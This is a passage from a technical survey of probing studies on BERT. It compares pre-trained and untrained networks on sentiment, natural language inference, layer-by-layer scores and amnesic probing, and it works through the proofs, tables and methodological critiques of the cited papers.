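No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made a matched layer-by-layer comparison on a large sentiment dataset. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) probes four related models, which generate text by gradually restoring corrupted words. The one most like BERT, MDLM, has 12 layers and learned by filling in masked words. Its sentiment accuracy is 80.9 percent at layer 0 and peaks at 84.7 percent at layer 8, so using context adds less than 4 points. In another 12-layer model, accuracy drops from 81.5 percent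 at layer 0 to 77.8 percent at layer 4 before it recovers. Dream, which has 7 billion parameters, starts at 88.5 percent and rises above 97 percent, which suggests that larger networks make more of the context readable. The study has no untrained baseline, so its layer-0 scores don't separate what the embeddings learned from what any fixed set of word vectors would provide.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) applies mean-pooled linear probes, including one for sentiment, at successive points in a model's pre-training. For another task, on moral language, it requires a probe to beat a word-count classifier by at least 10 points. The best emotion probe in *From Encoding to Generation* beats word counts by 9 points, so it would not meet that standard.

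The missing experiment would take little compute. It would train probes on every layer of frozen BERT-base and a set of untrained copies, using the full SST-2 training set. The untrained copies would be tested once with trained embeddings and once with random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that 20 untrained networks are enough for a result below the 5 percent significance threshold. Reporting accuracy separately for sentences with negation or contrast would show whether BERT's advantage is largest where adding up word scores fails.

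## Natural language inference

A sentiment probe can do well by adding up word scores, but an inference label depends on how two sentences relate. The hypothesis "The shop is closed" follows from the premise "The shop has shut for good", conflicts with "The shop is open" and is neutral given "The shop sells bread". Since the hypothesis alone doesn't determine the label, a classifier has to compare the two sentences, which a linear probe can't do by itself.

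### Why adding two scores fails

Suppose a network encodes the premise as a vector u and the hypothesis, separately, as a vector v. A linear probe that reads both gives each label the score

s = w·u + z·v + b,

where w and z are the probe's weights and b is its offset. The first term depends only on the premise and the second only on the hypothesis, so all the probe can do is score each sentence and add the scores.

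The smallest case that defeats it has two possible premises and two possible hypotheses. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019), a paper about misleading clues in inference data, uses this case as a toy dataset. Let each sentence be either "The shop is open" or "The shop is closed", and let the label be "same" or "different". Write f for the premise's score and g for the hypothesis's score, and let the probe answer "same" when their sum is above zero. To get all four pairs right, it needs

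f(open) + g(open) > 0
f(closed) + g(closed) > 0
f(open) + g(closed) < 0
f(closed) + g(open) < 0.

Adding the first two lines gives a positive total for the four scores, but adding the last two gives a negative total for the same scores. No choice of scores can satisfy all four lines, so the probe gets at most three pairs right. It can get three right with f(open) = 0, f(closed) = 2, g(open) = 2 and g(closed) = −1.

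| Premise | Hypothesis | Sum of scores | Probe's label | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | 2 | same | same |
| closed | closed | 1 | same | same |
| open | closed | −1 | different | different |
| closed | open | 4 | same | different |

The proof holds for any encoder, so neither pre-training nor more dimensions can help. The four points form a parallelogram with the two "same" pairs at opposite corners, and no flat surface can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. This doesn't contradict Cover's theorem, because the four points are not in general position. The theorem says that a flat surface in 768 dimensions can divide four points in any way only if they are.

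### Where the comparison can happen

BERT avoids the problem by reading both sentences in one input. Self-attention determines how much one token draws on another by multiplying a vector computed from the first by a vector computed from the second. A layer can therefore change the vector for "closed" differently depending on whether the premise contains "open" or "closed". If that change always points in roughly the same direction, a linear probe can detect it.

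An untrained BERT also computes these products, but they are much less useful. A trained network can learn to match a word with its copy or its opposite in the other sentence. In an untrained network, independent random matrices transform the two words' vectors, so the product for a word and its copy is as likely to be negative as positive. The non-linear feed-forward steps may still produce a weak signal of the comparison.

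Researchers can also make the comparison for the probe by giving it the elementwise product of u and v or the absolute difference |u − v|. If an encoder represents "open" as +1 and "closed" as −1, the product is +1 for matching sentences and −1 for the others, so a linear probe gets all four pairs right. The plain difference u − v doesn't help, because a linear probe can already compute it by giving u and v opposite weights.

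With such features, the non-linear computation happens outside the encoder. Even random vectors would solve the shop example, since a random vector of length 1 has a dot product of 1 with itself and close to 0 with an unrelated one. On real sentence pairs, the dot product roughly measures how many words the sentences share. This may be one reason Wieting and Kiela's random encoders came within a point of a trained one on inference. A fair comparison has to use the same features for both networks, and a high score doesn't show that either network compared the sentences.

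Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019), in *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, measured how much comparing the two sentences matters on SICK-E. Fine-tuned ELMo scored 83.8 percent with an added attention step between the sentences and 70.9 percent without it. They also fed frozen BERT's vectors into ESIM, a large inference model with its own attention between sentences. Accuracy was 85.5 percent when BERT processed the sentences together and 81.2 percent when it processed them separately. ESIM compares the sentences in both cases, so the 4.3-point difference shows only what BERT's own comparison adds.

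### What the hypothesis gives away

In the largest inference datasets, a model can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for both MultiNLI and its predecessor SNLI, whose premises are photo captions, and they used similar tricks repeatedly. A probe that adds two scores can therefore be useful on these datasets, though it would be of little use if the labels depended only on the relation between the sentences.

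*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes several of these tricks. Given an SNLI premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, the worker wrote a vaguer entailed hypothesis, that at least three people were there. The neutral hypothesis added a motive, that she was providing for her family, and the contradiction used "not". In MultiNLI, words such as "nothing" are associated with contradiction, "some" with entailment and "because" with the neutral label. Length is also a clue in SNLI, where 60 percent of entailed hypotheses have at most seven tokens, while the median neutral one has nine.

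SNLI's instructions to workers may have encouraged some of these habits. They included an example in which dogs running through a field are described as "animals outdoors", and both words are strong signs of entailment in the dataset.

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues did the same with a recurrent network in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). In MultiNLI, "matched" pairs come from the same kinds of text as the training data, and "mismatched" pairs come from other kinds.

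| What the classifier uses | SNLI (%) | MultiNLI matched (%) | MultiNLI mismatched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (majority label) | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| Hypothesis only, fastText (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| Hypothesis only, recurrent network (Poliak and colleagues) | 69.0 | 55.5 | 55.2 |

Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets and found that the problem varied among them. On SICK, whose makers generated the sentences by rule and asked people only to judge them, the network did no better than the majority baseline. On a dataset converted automatically from another task, it scored 86.6 percent, above the best published result for systems that read both sentences.

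An untrained BERT can share much of this advantage. FastText needs little more than information about which words occur, and random vectors roughly preserve that information. A probe on an untrained BERT could therefore score well above 35 percent on MultiNLI without comparing the premise with the hypothesis.

A linear probe on the untrained network will probably not reach 54 percent if the two sentences share one input and the probe reads the average of all the tokens, because the average mixes the premise's words with the hypothesis's. At layer 0, BERT marks which sentence a token belongs to by adding a vector that is the same for every word in that sentence, so a linear probe can't score "nothing" differently in the hypothesis and the premise. Encoding the sentences separately would solve this problem and should raise the untrained network's score.

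Gururangan and colleagues also split the test pairs into those that fastText got right from the hypothesis alone ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). DIIN, the best of three inference models they tested, scored 87.6 percent on MultiNLI's easy matched pairs and 64.1 percent on the hard ones. As a test set for comparing BERT with an untrained copy, the hard pairs have the same flaw as Ray Choudhury and Kalra's filtered words. Many contain clues that point to the wrong label, so a probe that relies on those clues could score below chance, which would exaggerate the gap.

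### Frozen BERT on three datasets

Lee and colleagues' experiments with frozen layers cover two inference datasets besides MultiNLI. In QNLI, the task is to decide whether a passage answers a question. For example, "The bridge opened in 1932" answers "When did the bridge open?", while "Workers repaint the bridge every five years" does not. QNLI comes from a reading-comprehension dataset, and its two labels are about equally common. RTE also has two labels. Its text pairs come from news and Wikipedia, and it has only about 2,500 training examples.

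Two other studies provide a check. Bassignana, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence > Intuition*, trained a three-layer classifier on the average of BERT-base's token vectors. Dervishi, Videau and LeCun (2026), in *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders*, used a strictly linear probe, but on a new 239-million-parameter BERT of modern design, which they trained only to fill in missing words. Their probe is a ridge regression, which chooses the weights W that minimise

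‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where X holds the frozen vectors, Y the labels as numbers, and λ sets the penalty on large weights.

| Study | MultiNLI, frozen / fine-tuned (%) | QNLI, frozen / fine-tuned (%) | RTE, frozen / fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 56.4 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 91.4 | 57.5 / 67.6 |
| Bassignana and colleagues | 59.2 / 81.9 | 75.8 / 88.2 | 56.3 / 62.1 |
| Dervishi and colleagues | 58.6 / 86.5 | 74.8 / 90.0 | 59.9 / 85.3 |

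The frozen scores are close even though the classifiers range from a linear probe to a three-layer network. On MultiNLI, Lee and colleagues' frozen BERT scores 21 points above the majority baseline but 0.9 points above Poliak and colleagues' network, which is given only the hypothesis. Most of the gain over the baseline could therefore come from the hypothesis alone rather than from inference.

The classifier on frozen BERT may still have used the premise. Poliak and colleagues trained a whole network on the hypotheses, while Lee and colleagues' classifier used fixed vectors and may have picked up fewer of the clues. A direct test would be to give frozen BERT the hypothesis alone and measure how far accuracy falls.

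QNLI is better evidence that frozen BERT encodes some comparison between the question and the passage, since a score of 74.5 percent is about 25 points above guessing. But Poliak and colleagues did not test QNLI, so it's unclear how much a classifier could learn from the question or the passage alone. The RTE scores are very weak evidence because the development set has only 277 pairs. A score of 57.5 percent has a standard error of about 3 points, and it is only 4.8 points above the 52.7 percent obtained by always choosing the more common label.

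Frozen BERT's vectors contain more than these classifiers can extract. Peters and colleagues trained ESIM on top of frozen BERT and got 84.6 percent on MultiNLI, the same as with fine-tuning. But ESIM learns much of the task itself, and Gururangan and colleagues measured 74.1 percent for a version without BERT. BERT's vectors therefore seem to add about 10 points to a model that already compares the sentences. The two studies are not exactly matched, and ESIM with BERT could use all the layers instead of only the last.

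The results of Dervishi and colleagues suggest that the pre-training task affects how easily a linear probe can read inference labels. They also trained an Electra model, with the same text and main network as their BERT, to detect words that another network had replaced. Its linear probe scored 69.2 percent on MultiNLI, 10.6 points above BERT's, although fine-tuning brought the two models within 2.2 points. NeoBERT, a recent model that fills in missing words, scored 88.9 percent with fine-tuning but only 47.9 percent with a linear probe. The probe's score is lower than those of both classifiers that read only the hypothesis, so inference labels can be very hard to read linearly even in a network that does well after fine-tuning.

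### What next-sentence prediction may contribute

Next-sentence prediction is the only part of BERT's pre-training that trains it to classify pairs of texts. Peters and colleagues think this explains why fine-tuning BERT works especially well for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

Next-sentence prediction probably helps less with inference, because a network can often recognise a random second text by its topic. "The shop is open" and "The shop is closed" share a topic, so a network that had learned only to match topics would treat them as a good pair and wouldn't separate contradiction from entailment. Topic could be more useful in QNLI, where a passage on the wrong subject can't answer the question.

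RoBERTa-base was pre-trained without next-sentence prediction, yet Bassignana and colleagues got better results from its frozen vectors than from BERT's. With mean pooling, it scored 64.2 percent on MultiNLI, compared with 59.2 for BERT, and 78.1 percent on QNLI, compared with 75.8. It also scored higher on both datasets when the classifier used only the first token. Next-sentence prediction is therefore not necessary for scores at this level, although RoBERTa had more training text, which may have outweighed any loss from dropping the task.

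One result from Lee and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite, but probably only because the classifier on top of frozen RoBERTa-base learned very little, whatever information about sentence pairs the vectors contained. On a test of sentence similarity, frozen BERT-base's predictions had a correlation of 78.1 with human ratings (on a scale where 100 is perfect), and frozen RoBERTa-base's had only 20.0. Frozen RoBERTa also scored exactly zero on a test of whether single sentences are grammatical, which is what a classifier gets if it always gives the same answer.

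### The least well measured gap

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not include inference in its comparisons with untrained networks. No published study appears to probe pre-trained BERT and random copies of it on MultiNLI, layer by layer, with the same probe. The inference gap is therefore the least well measured of the four. If an untrained BERT scores between the majority baseline and fastText's 54 percent, the gap on MultiNLI could be from about 2 to 24 points.

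Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, come closest to such a test. They probe BERT and other models on MultiNLI, RTE and two more sentence tasks, and compare them with random vectors. Instead of accuracy, they use the evidence, which is the probability that a type of probe gives to the correct labels, averaged over all the weights it could have had before training:

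p(labels | vectors) = ∫ p(labels | vectors, weights) p(weights) d(weights).

A very flexible probe spreads its probability over many possible labelings, so its evidence is high only if the data justify the flexibility. On RTE, the pre-trained models' evidence was barely higher than that of random vectors, and the best probe was always linear. Immer and colleagues suspect that these probes mostly learned to give the majority label, and attribute this to averaging the token vectors. If they encoded the two texts separately, as their description suggests, a linear probe also could not compare the texts.

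The random baseline used by Immer and colleagues is much weaker than an untrained BERT. It draws a new random vector for every example, so even two identical sentences get unrelated vectors, and the probe can learn only how common each label is. Their claim that random representations contain no linguistic property by construction is true of these vectors but not of an untrained BERT, which keeps a rough record of the words.

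In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) started from a randomly initialized BERT, but they trained all its weights on each task. The table compares the results with those of BERT fine-tuned from its pre-trained weights.

| Task | Trained from random weights (%) | Fine-tuned from pre-trained weights (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 80.5 | 92.0 | 11.5 |
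| MultiNLI | 61.0 | 78.6 | 17.6 |
| QNLI | 49.5 | 84.4 | 34.9 |
| RTE | 52.7 | 64.6 | 11.9 |

Without pre-training, the network learned sentiment fairly well, largely because sentiment can be predicted by scoring individual words. On MultiNLI it scored only about 5 points higher than the classifiers that read just the hypothesis. On QNLI it did no better than guessing, even with more than 100,000 labelled examples, while Lee and colleagues' small classifier on frozen, pre-trained BERT scored 74.5 percent. Pre-training apparently gave BERT a way of relating two texts that is hard to learn from labels alone.

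These differences were measured by training all of BERT's weights, not by probing frozen ones. Training all the weights can fail in ways that training a small probe on fixed vectors does not, so a probe on an untrained, frozen BERT might score above 49.5 percent on QNLI.

*Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (Tamkin, Singh et al., 2020) probed each layer for QNLI, but only in pre-trained BERT. Linear probes on each layer's averaged token vectors scored near chance in the first six layers. The same happened for sentiment, where a probe should do well in early layers just by scoring words, so the QNLI result may not mean that BERT needs several layers to build a readable comparison of the question and the passage. The probes were trained with a very small learning rate suited to fine-tuning, and may not have learned to use all the information in those layers.

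### Properties that inference did not need

Researchers have also used inference to test whether a network encodes only what its training task requires. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders on MultiNLI and then probed them for the tense of a sentence's main verb. Tense can matter for inference, since "The shop closed" does not entail "The shop is closing". To make tense useless for the task, they trained a second set of encoders only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They did the same for the grammatical number of subjects and objects, keeping only singular ones.

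The probes did only slightly worse, if at all, on the second set, whereas they should have done much worse if the encoders had kept only what helped them choose a label. The table shows the results for a recurrent encoder that averages its word vectors. The comparison encoders trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, and guessing is right half the time.

| Property | Training pairs | Probe, ordinary training (%) | Probe, property held constant (%) |
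|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 69,652 | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject singular or plural | 102,452 | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object singular or plural | 43,178 | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The probe can't have reached these scores by memorising words, because the words that reveal the property in its test sentences did not appear in its training sentences. Much of the information came from the encoders' initial GloVe word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors and trained them on the full inference dataset, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. Even then, holding tense constant during the encoder's training made almost no difference to the probe's accuracy. A probe on an untrained encoder might also achieve some of the remaining 11 points above guessing, because the encoder would preserve familiar word forms.

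A probe can therefore read a label from BERT much more accurately than from an untrained copy even if guessing missing words doesn't require information about that label. Pre-training may have produced that information as a by-product.

Ravichander and colleagues deliberately produced such a by-product in an artificial "same or different" task. The encoder was given two strings of letters and had to classify whether both began with the same letter, "a" or "b". The researchers inserted a "c" at random into half the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" far more often than chance. Shrinking the encoder's hidden layer, from 600 units to as few as 10, made the "c" harder to detect but left accuracy on the main task about the same. Larger encoders seem to keep irrelevant information partly because they have the capacity to store it.

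## Which layers hold the gap, and whether the network uses it

Most of the gaps above compare BERT with an untrained copy at a single layer, usually the last. The choice of layer matters because each pre-trained layer adds information from the sentence to each word's vector, while each random layer mostly passes on the word's identity and blurs it. A gap at any layer shows only that a probe can read the label there. To find out whether BERT uses the label, researchers damage the network and measure what it can no longer do.

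### Scores at each layer

Liu and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on every layer of cased BERT-base. The table gives some of their scores for part-of-speech tags on the English Web Treebank and named entities on CoNLL-2003.

| Layer | Part-of-speech tags | Named entities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.8 | 53.5 |
| 1 | 90.6 | 66.9 |
| 2 | 93.7 | 71.1 |
| 4 | 94.6 | 77.3 |
| 6 | 95.2 | 80.8 |
| 8 | 95.2 | 82.5 |
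| 9 | 94.9 | 82.7 |
| 12 | 93.9 | 80.6 |

The first two layers provide about four-fifths of the total improvement over layer 0 for part-of-speech tags and about three-fifths for named entities, where the score keeps rising until layer 9. The difference is probably because a tag often depends on the words next to it, while the type of a name can depend on words further away.

Both scores fall again near the top. Liu and colleagues suggest that a fixed-size vector can hold only a limited amount of information, so features specific to predicting words displace more general ones. They tested this on versions of ELMo by retraining the word-prediction classifier on each layer. The layers best at predicting words tended to do worse on the probing tasks.

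A probe on layer 0 gets 86.8 percent of tags right, about 23 points more than a probe on the last layer of Ray Choudhury and Kalra's random BERT. By this estimate, BERT's trained embeddings account for nearly three-quarters of the pre-trained network's lead, compared with the two-thirds estimated earlier from GloVe. The new estimate may be too high, because the random BERT's twelve layers make words harder to tell apart.

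Liu and colleagues probed an untrained ELMo but not an untrained BERT. The table compares the untrained ELMo with the pre-trained one, using scores averaged over several tasks.

| ELMo layer | Untrained | Pre-trained | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.1 | 64.4 | 12 |
| 1 | 39.3 | 79.1 | 40 |
| 2 | 39.4 | 77.7 | 38 |

The gap more than triples between layer 0 and layer 1, growing by 28 points. About 15 of those points come from the pre-trained network's improvement and 13 from the untrained network's decline, so a gap that grows with depth can exaggerate how much the trained layers add. Random transformer layers should lose less than random LSTM layers because they have residual connections, but in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* they also made place names harder to read.

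BERT's trained layers preserve the input word too. *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (2020) took vectors from intermediate layers and fed them into the output layer, which normally receives only the last layer's vectors. In most of the BERT-type models it tested, this recovered the input word more than 80 percent of the time. BERT-large recovered it much less often despite having the same residual connections, so those connections can't fully explain the result.

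### A weighted mix of layers

Older language software often worked in stages. One program tagged the words, the next used the tags to work out the sentence structure, and later ones handled meaning. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) looked for the same order in BERT's layers. They applied the nonlinear edge probes from Tenney's earlier study to eight tasks.

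Each probe reads a weighted mix of all the layers. For token i in a network with L layers, the mix is

h_i = γ (s_0 h_i^(0) + s_1 h_i^(1) + … + s_L h_i^(L)),

where h_i^(ℓ) is the token's vector at layer ℓ. The weights s are positive and add up to 1, and γ rescales the result. The probe learns these numbers along with its other weights, while BERT stays frozen. Tenney and colleagues summarise the mix by its centre of gravity,

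0·s_0 + 1·s_1 + 2·s_2 + … + L·s_L.

A probe that puts all its weight on layer 6 has the same centre of gravity, 6, as a probe that divides its weight equally between layers 2 and 10.

Their other measure asks how much each layer improves the score. They train a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and call the improvement from adding layer ℓ

Δ_ℓ = score with layers 0 to ℓ − score with layers 0 to ℓ−1.

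The expected layer is the average of the layer numbers from 1 to L, weighted by these improvements:

(1·Δ_1 + 2·Δ_2 + … + L·Δ_L) / (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_L).

The expected layer leaves out whatever the probe can do with the embeddings alone. The probe already gets 89 percent of part-of-speech tags right at layer 0, so for this task the expected layer describes only the small remainder.

Tenney and colleagues report that in the 24-layer BERT-large, part-of-speech tags come first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). BERT-base has the same general order. Named entities fit this order less neatly, because the probe labels many of them correctly after one layer and the rest only gradually over later layers.

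Most of the improvement comes in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights are concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think the probes can label many easy cases from simple clues in the early layers, while hard cases require later layers.

Individual sentences can also depart from the order. In a sports report containing "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes for early layers label "toronto" as a place. The label changes to organisation once the probe for semantic roles identifies "toronto" as the thing being "smoked", so the entity type depends on a role that should come later in the pipeline.

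None of these measurements includes an untrained network. A random first layer also mixes neighbouring words into each vector, so some of the improvement at layer 1 might occur without pre-training.

### Objections to the layer order

In *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?* (2019), Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah reached a similar conclusion from ten sentence tasks. They placed surface features such as sentence length in BERT's lower layers, syntax in the middle layers and meaning in the upper layers. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022), Niu, Lu and Penn re-analysed the results of both studies and found the evidence for a pipeline inconclusive.

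In Jawahar and colleagues' results, all three syntactic tasks and four of the five tasks about meaning peak between layers 6 and 9. The differences between layers can also be tiny, such as the 0.3 points between layers 6 and 11 for the tense of the main verb. Niu and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, to compare the order of the tasks' best layers with the supposed pipeline. It was 0.60 for all ten tasks but only 0.27 without the surface tasks.

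Tenney and colleagues' expected layers correlate with the pipeline at 0.93, while the centres of gravity correlate at only 0.32. Niu and colleagues argue that even the expected layers could mislead, because averaging treats layer numbers as distances when they only give an order. The average also rises when the improvements are spread out, even if most come early.

Suppose a 24-layer network makes 70 percent of its improvement on one task at layer 1 and spreads the rest evenly over all 24 layers. The average layer for the evenly spread part is 12.5, so the expected layer is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 12.5, or about 4.5. If another task makes only 30 percent of its improvement at layer 1, its expected layer is about 9. The second task looks twice as deep, even though layer 1 contributes more than any other layer in both. A similar effect may be present in the real data, where six of the eight tasks improve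 most at layer 1 and all eight improve most within the first four layers.

Adding a layer sometimes lowers a probe's score, even though the probe still has access to everything it had before. Tenney and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. If so, any improvement depends on both what the layer contains and how well the probe trains.

Niu and colleagues then built a probe, GridLoc, which learns separate weights for layers and token positions and can change them for each sentence. They trained it from 20 random starting points for each task. The layer it weighted most varied between sentences and between training runs, but the word it weighted most was much more stable. For tense, the probe consistently relied on the verb or a word piece containing its ending. This suggests that findings about where a label is located in the sentence are more reliable than findings about its layer.

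Researchers still use the layer order. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) repeats it but refers readers to Niu and colleagues' criticism, and *Derivational Probing* (2025) calculates expected layers for grammatical structures in BERT. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) gives another reason for uncertainty, noting that layer probing results depend partly on which linguistic theory the annotators followed when labeling the data.

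### Word identity and inflection in newer models

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, from BERT-base to models with 8 billion parameters, in six languages. Their probes predicted a word's dictionary form and its inflection ("walk" and past tense for "walked"). At each layer they compared a linear probe with one with a hidden layer of 64 units. They used a control task with a random label for each word form instead of an untrained network, and subtracted accuracy on the control task from accuracy on the real task to get the selectivity.

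In English, linear probes identify a word's dictionary form with 80 to 100 percent accuracy in the early layers, but accuracy falls with depth, most steeply in BERT and similar models. The probes identify inflection with about 90 to 100 percent accuracy at every layer. Trained networks therefore seem to make individual words harder to identify while keeping their grammatical form readable. Li and Subramani point out that the comparison isn't quite fair, because dictionary forms far outnumber inflections and many are rare.

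Selectivity is 40 to 60 points for inflection but close to zero for dictionary forms. A word's dictionary form rarely depends on the sentence, so a probe can learn it well by memorising words. The non-linear probe is usually less selective than the linear one on both tasks because much of its extra capacity goes into memorising, as it did with random BERT.

Li and Subramani also probed the attention output before the residual connection adds it to the old vector. In the middle layers, probes on this output identified words' dictionary forms with about 20 to 40 percent accuracy, compared with 60 to 90 percent for probes on the full vectors. So in trained networks, the residual connections carry much of the information about a word's identity to higher layers, as we would expect them to in random networks.

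For two of the larger models, the researchers repeated the measurements at different points in pre-training. Accuracy on inflection was high at the earliest point and improved only slightly, but selectivity rose quickly, so accuracy on the random labels must have fallen. Early in training, a probe could apparently score well by memorising words, and further training made this harder without making inflection harder to read.

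### Replacing layers before fine-tuning

An untrained BERT shows that a network need not use a label that a probe can read. The linear probe on random BERT got about 63.5 percent of tags right, yet the network can't predict words any better than chance. Ravichander and colleagues found that trained encoders can also retain properties that their task doesn't require.

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether a probe's score at a layer predicts how useful that layer's weights are for learning a new task. They kept BERT-base's trained embeddings and first k layers, gave the later layers new random weights, and then fine-tuned the whole network. They repeated this for every k from 0 to 12 on sentiment (SST-2), question answering (QNLI) and judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). The training sets had 500, 5,000 or 50,000 examples, except for CoLA, which has fewer than 50,000.

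Their linear probes on the first six layers were near chance for CoLA, as they were for QNLI and sentiment. Yet keeping those six layers and randomising the rest led to much better results after fine-tuning than randomising all twelve. A layer can evidently contain useful weights even when a linear probe can't predict the answer from its output. For example, it might match words in a question with words in a passage, which a later layer then turns into a decision.

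The amount of fine-tuning data changed which layers mattered. With large training sets, the early layers usually gave more of the benefit, perhaps because fine-tuning could rebuild the later ones. With 500 examples, the results followed the probe scores more closely. Fine-tuning makes fewer updates on a small set, so the result depends more on what the layers already compute.

In another experiment, Tamkin and colleagues randomised or kept blocks of three layers. Performance on QNLI depended almost entirely on the first four layers, while performance on sentiment fell most when the middle layers were randomised. Randomising just one layer usually did little damage. But when they shuffled the order of the trained layers, the fine-tuned network did only slightly better than one that started with random layers. The benefit of pre-training therefore depends on each layer receiving the kind of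 input it was trained on.

These experiments measure how much the weights help BERT learn a new task. They do not show whether BERT used sentiment or grammaticality to predict words during pre-training.

### Why the early sentiment probes may have failed

The near-chance sentiment scores are hard to believe, since Wieting and Kiela's classifier got 80 percent of SST-2 right using only averaged GloVe vectors. Tamkin and colleagues also averaged the token vectors, and their probes had all 67,000 training examples.

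The most likely cause is Tamkin and colleagues' very small learning rate of 0.00002. The learning rate sets how far each training step can move the probe's weights. Liu and colleagues used 0.001, 50 times higher, and *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* used 0.01 for mean-pooled probes, including one for sentiment.

Adam, the usual training method, moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each step. With eight examples per step, one pass through SST-2 takes about 8,400 steps, so a weight can move up to about 0.17 at the lower rate and 8.4 at Liu and colleagues' rate. Tamkin and colleagues allowed up to forty passes, enough for a weight to move about 6.7 in total, so the low rate did not make learning impossible. But they stopped training when results on held-out data no longer improved, which could have happened before the probe had learned much.

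If this explanation is right, the contrast between probing and fine-tuning is much weaker for sentiment than it seems. It may still hold for the other tasks, because an ungrammatical sentence can contain the same words as a grammatical one, and QNLI requires comparing two texts. For those tasks, early layers may really contain little that a linear probe can read. Training the same probes at a higher learning rate would show which results hold.

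### Removing parts of speech from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested more directly whether BERT uses a property. They removed the property from the last layer's vectors and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words.

To remove a property, they first train a linear classifier to predict it. Suppose the classifier relies on one direction in the 768-dimensional space, given by a vector w of length 1. They replace each vector h with

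h′ = h − (w·h) w.

Since w·h′ = 0 for every word, the direction w no longer distinguishes the labels. Another classifier may still find the label in other directions, so the method trains a new one, removes its directions too, and repeats until a linear classifier beats the majority baseline by no more than about one point. With 12 part-of-speech tags, each round removes up to 12 directions.

Removing so many directions could harm BERT whatever information they held. As a control, Elazar and colleagues remove the same number of random directions. If removing the directions that encode the property does more damage than removing random ones, they conclude that BERT was using the property.

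The test used both visible and masked words. With visible words, BERT only has to reproduce a word in its input, and it succeeds 94 percent of the time. In the masked version, which is closer to pre-training, BERT originally gets 57.0 percent of words right on the text used for part-of-speech tags and 57.7 percent on the text used for the other properties.

| Property (masked words) | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Words right, random removal (%) | Words right, property removed (%) |
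|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 broad part-of-speech tags | 240 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| 45 detailed part-of-speech tags | 675 | 78.3 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Named entities | 95 | 90.7 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 35 | 85.5 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of a phrase | 52 | 83.2 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

A probe's score is a poor guide to how much BERT uses a property. The probe for phrase starts beats its majority baseline by 26 points, but removing that property lowers BERT's performance by less than one point more than random removal does. The probe for named entities beats its baseline by less than 5 points, yet removing entity labels lowers performance by 8.5 points more than random removal does.

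Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy for a property and its importance to word prediction across the six properties they tested. This is weak evidence for a general rule, since a rank correlation over six properties has to reach about 0.89 to be significant. The phrase results also don't rule out that the network uses phrase boundaries in other layers. Removing them from earlier layers instead harmed word prediction most around layers 5 to 7.

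Removing the broad part-of-speech tags lowers BERT's accuracy on some masked words far more than on others. Accuracy falls from 82 to 17 percent on determiners such as "the" and from 78 to 4 percent on conjunctions, but only from 43 to 34 percent on nouns. Knowing the part of speech narrows the choice much more for a conjunction than for a noun, because there are only a few conjunctions and thousands of nouns. Without the tags, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" in one sentence and "a" with "final" in another.

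The layer where part-of-speech information matters most also depends on whether the word is visible. For masked words, removing this information does the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12. For visible words, removing it does the most damage at layer 11, although a probe can read the tags well at every layer. Tenney and colleagues, who also used visible words, placed part-of-speech tags in the early layers. The results are compatible if the tags become readable in early layers and BERT relies on them later.

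Later layers can sometimes rebuild information that researchers remove from earlier ones. When the input words were not masked, removing information about the tags from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points. The method removes only what a linear classifier can find, so later layers may recover the information from non-linear traces or from the other words.

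### A repeat with gentler removal

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the part-of-speech tests five years later in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and could not reproduce one of the main results. In their run, removing the detailed tags with the original method did less damage than removing random directions. The number of rounds the method needs varies by chance, and their run needed more, which left so little of each vector that the comparison with random directions was no longer informative.

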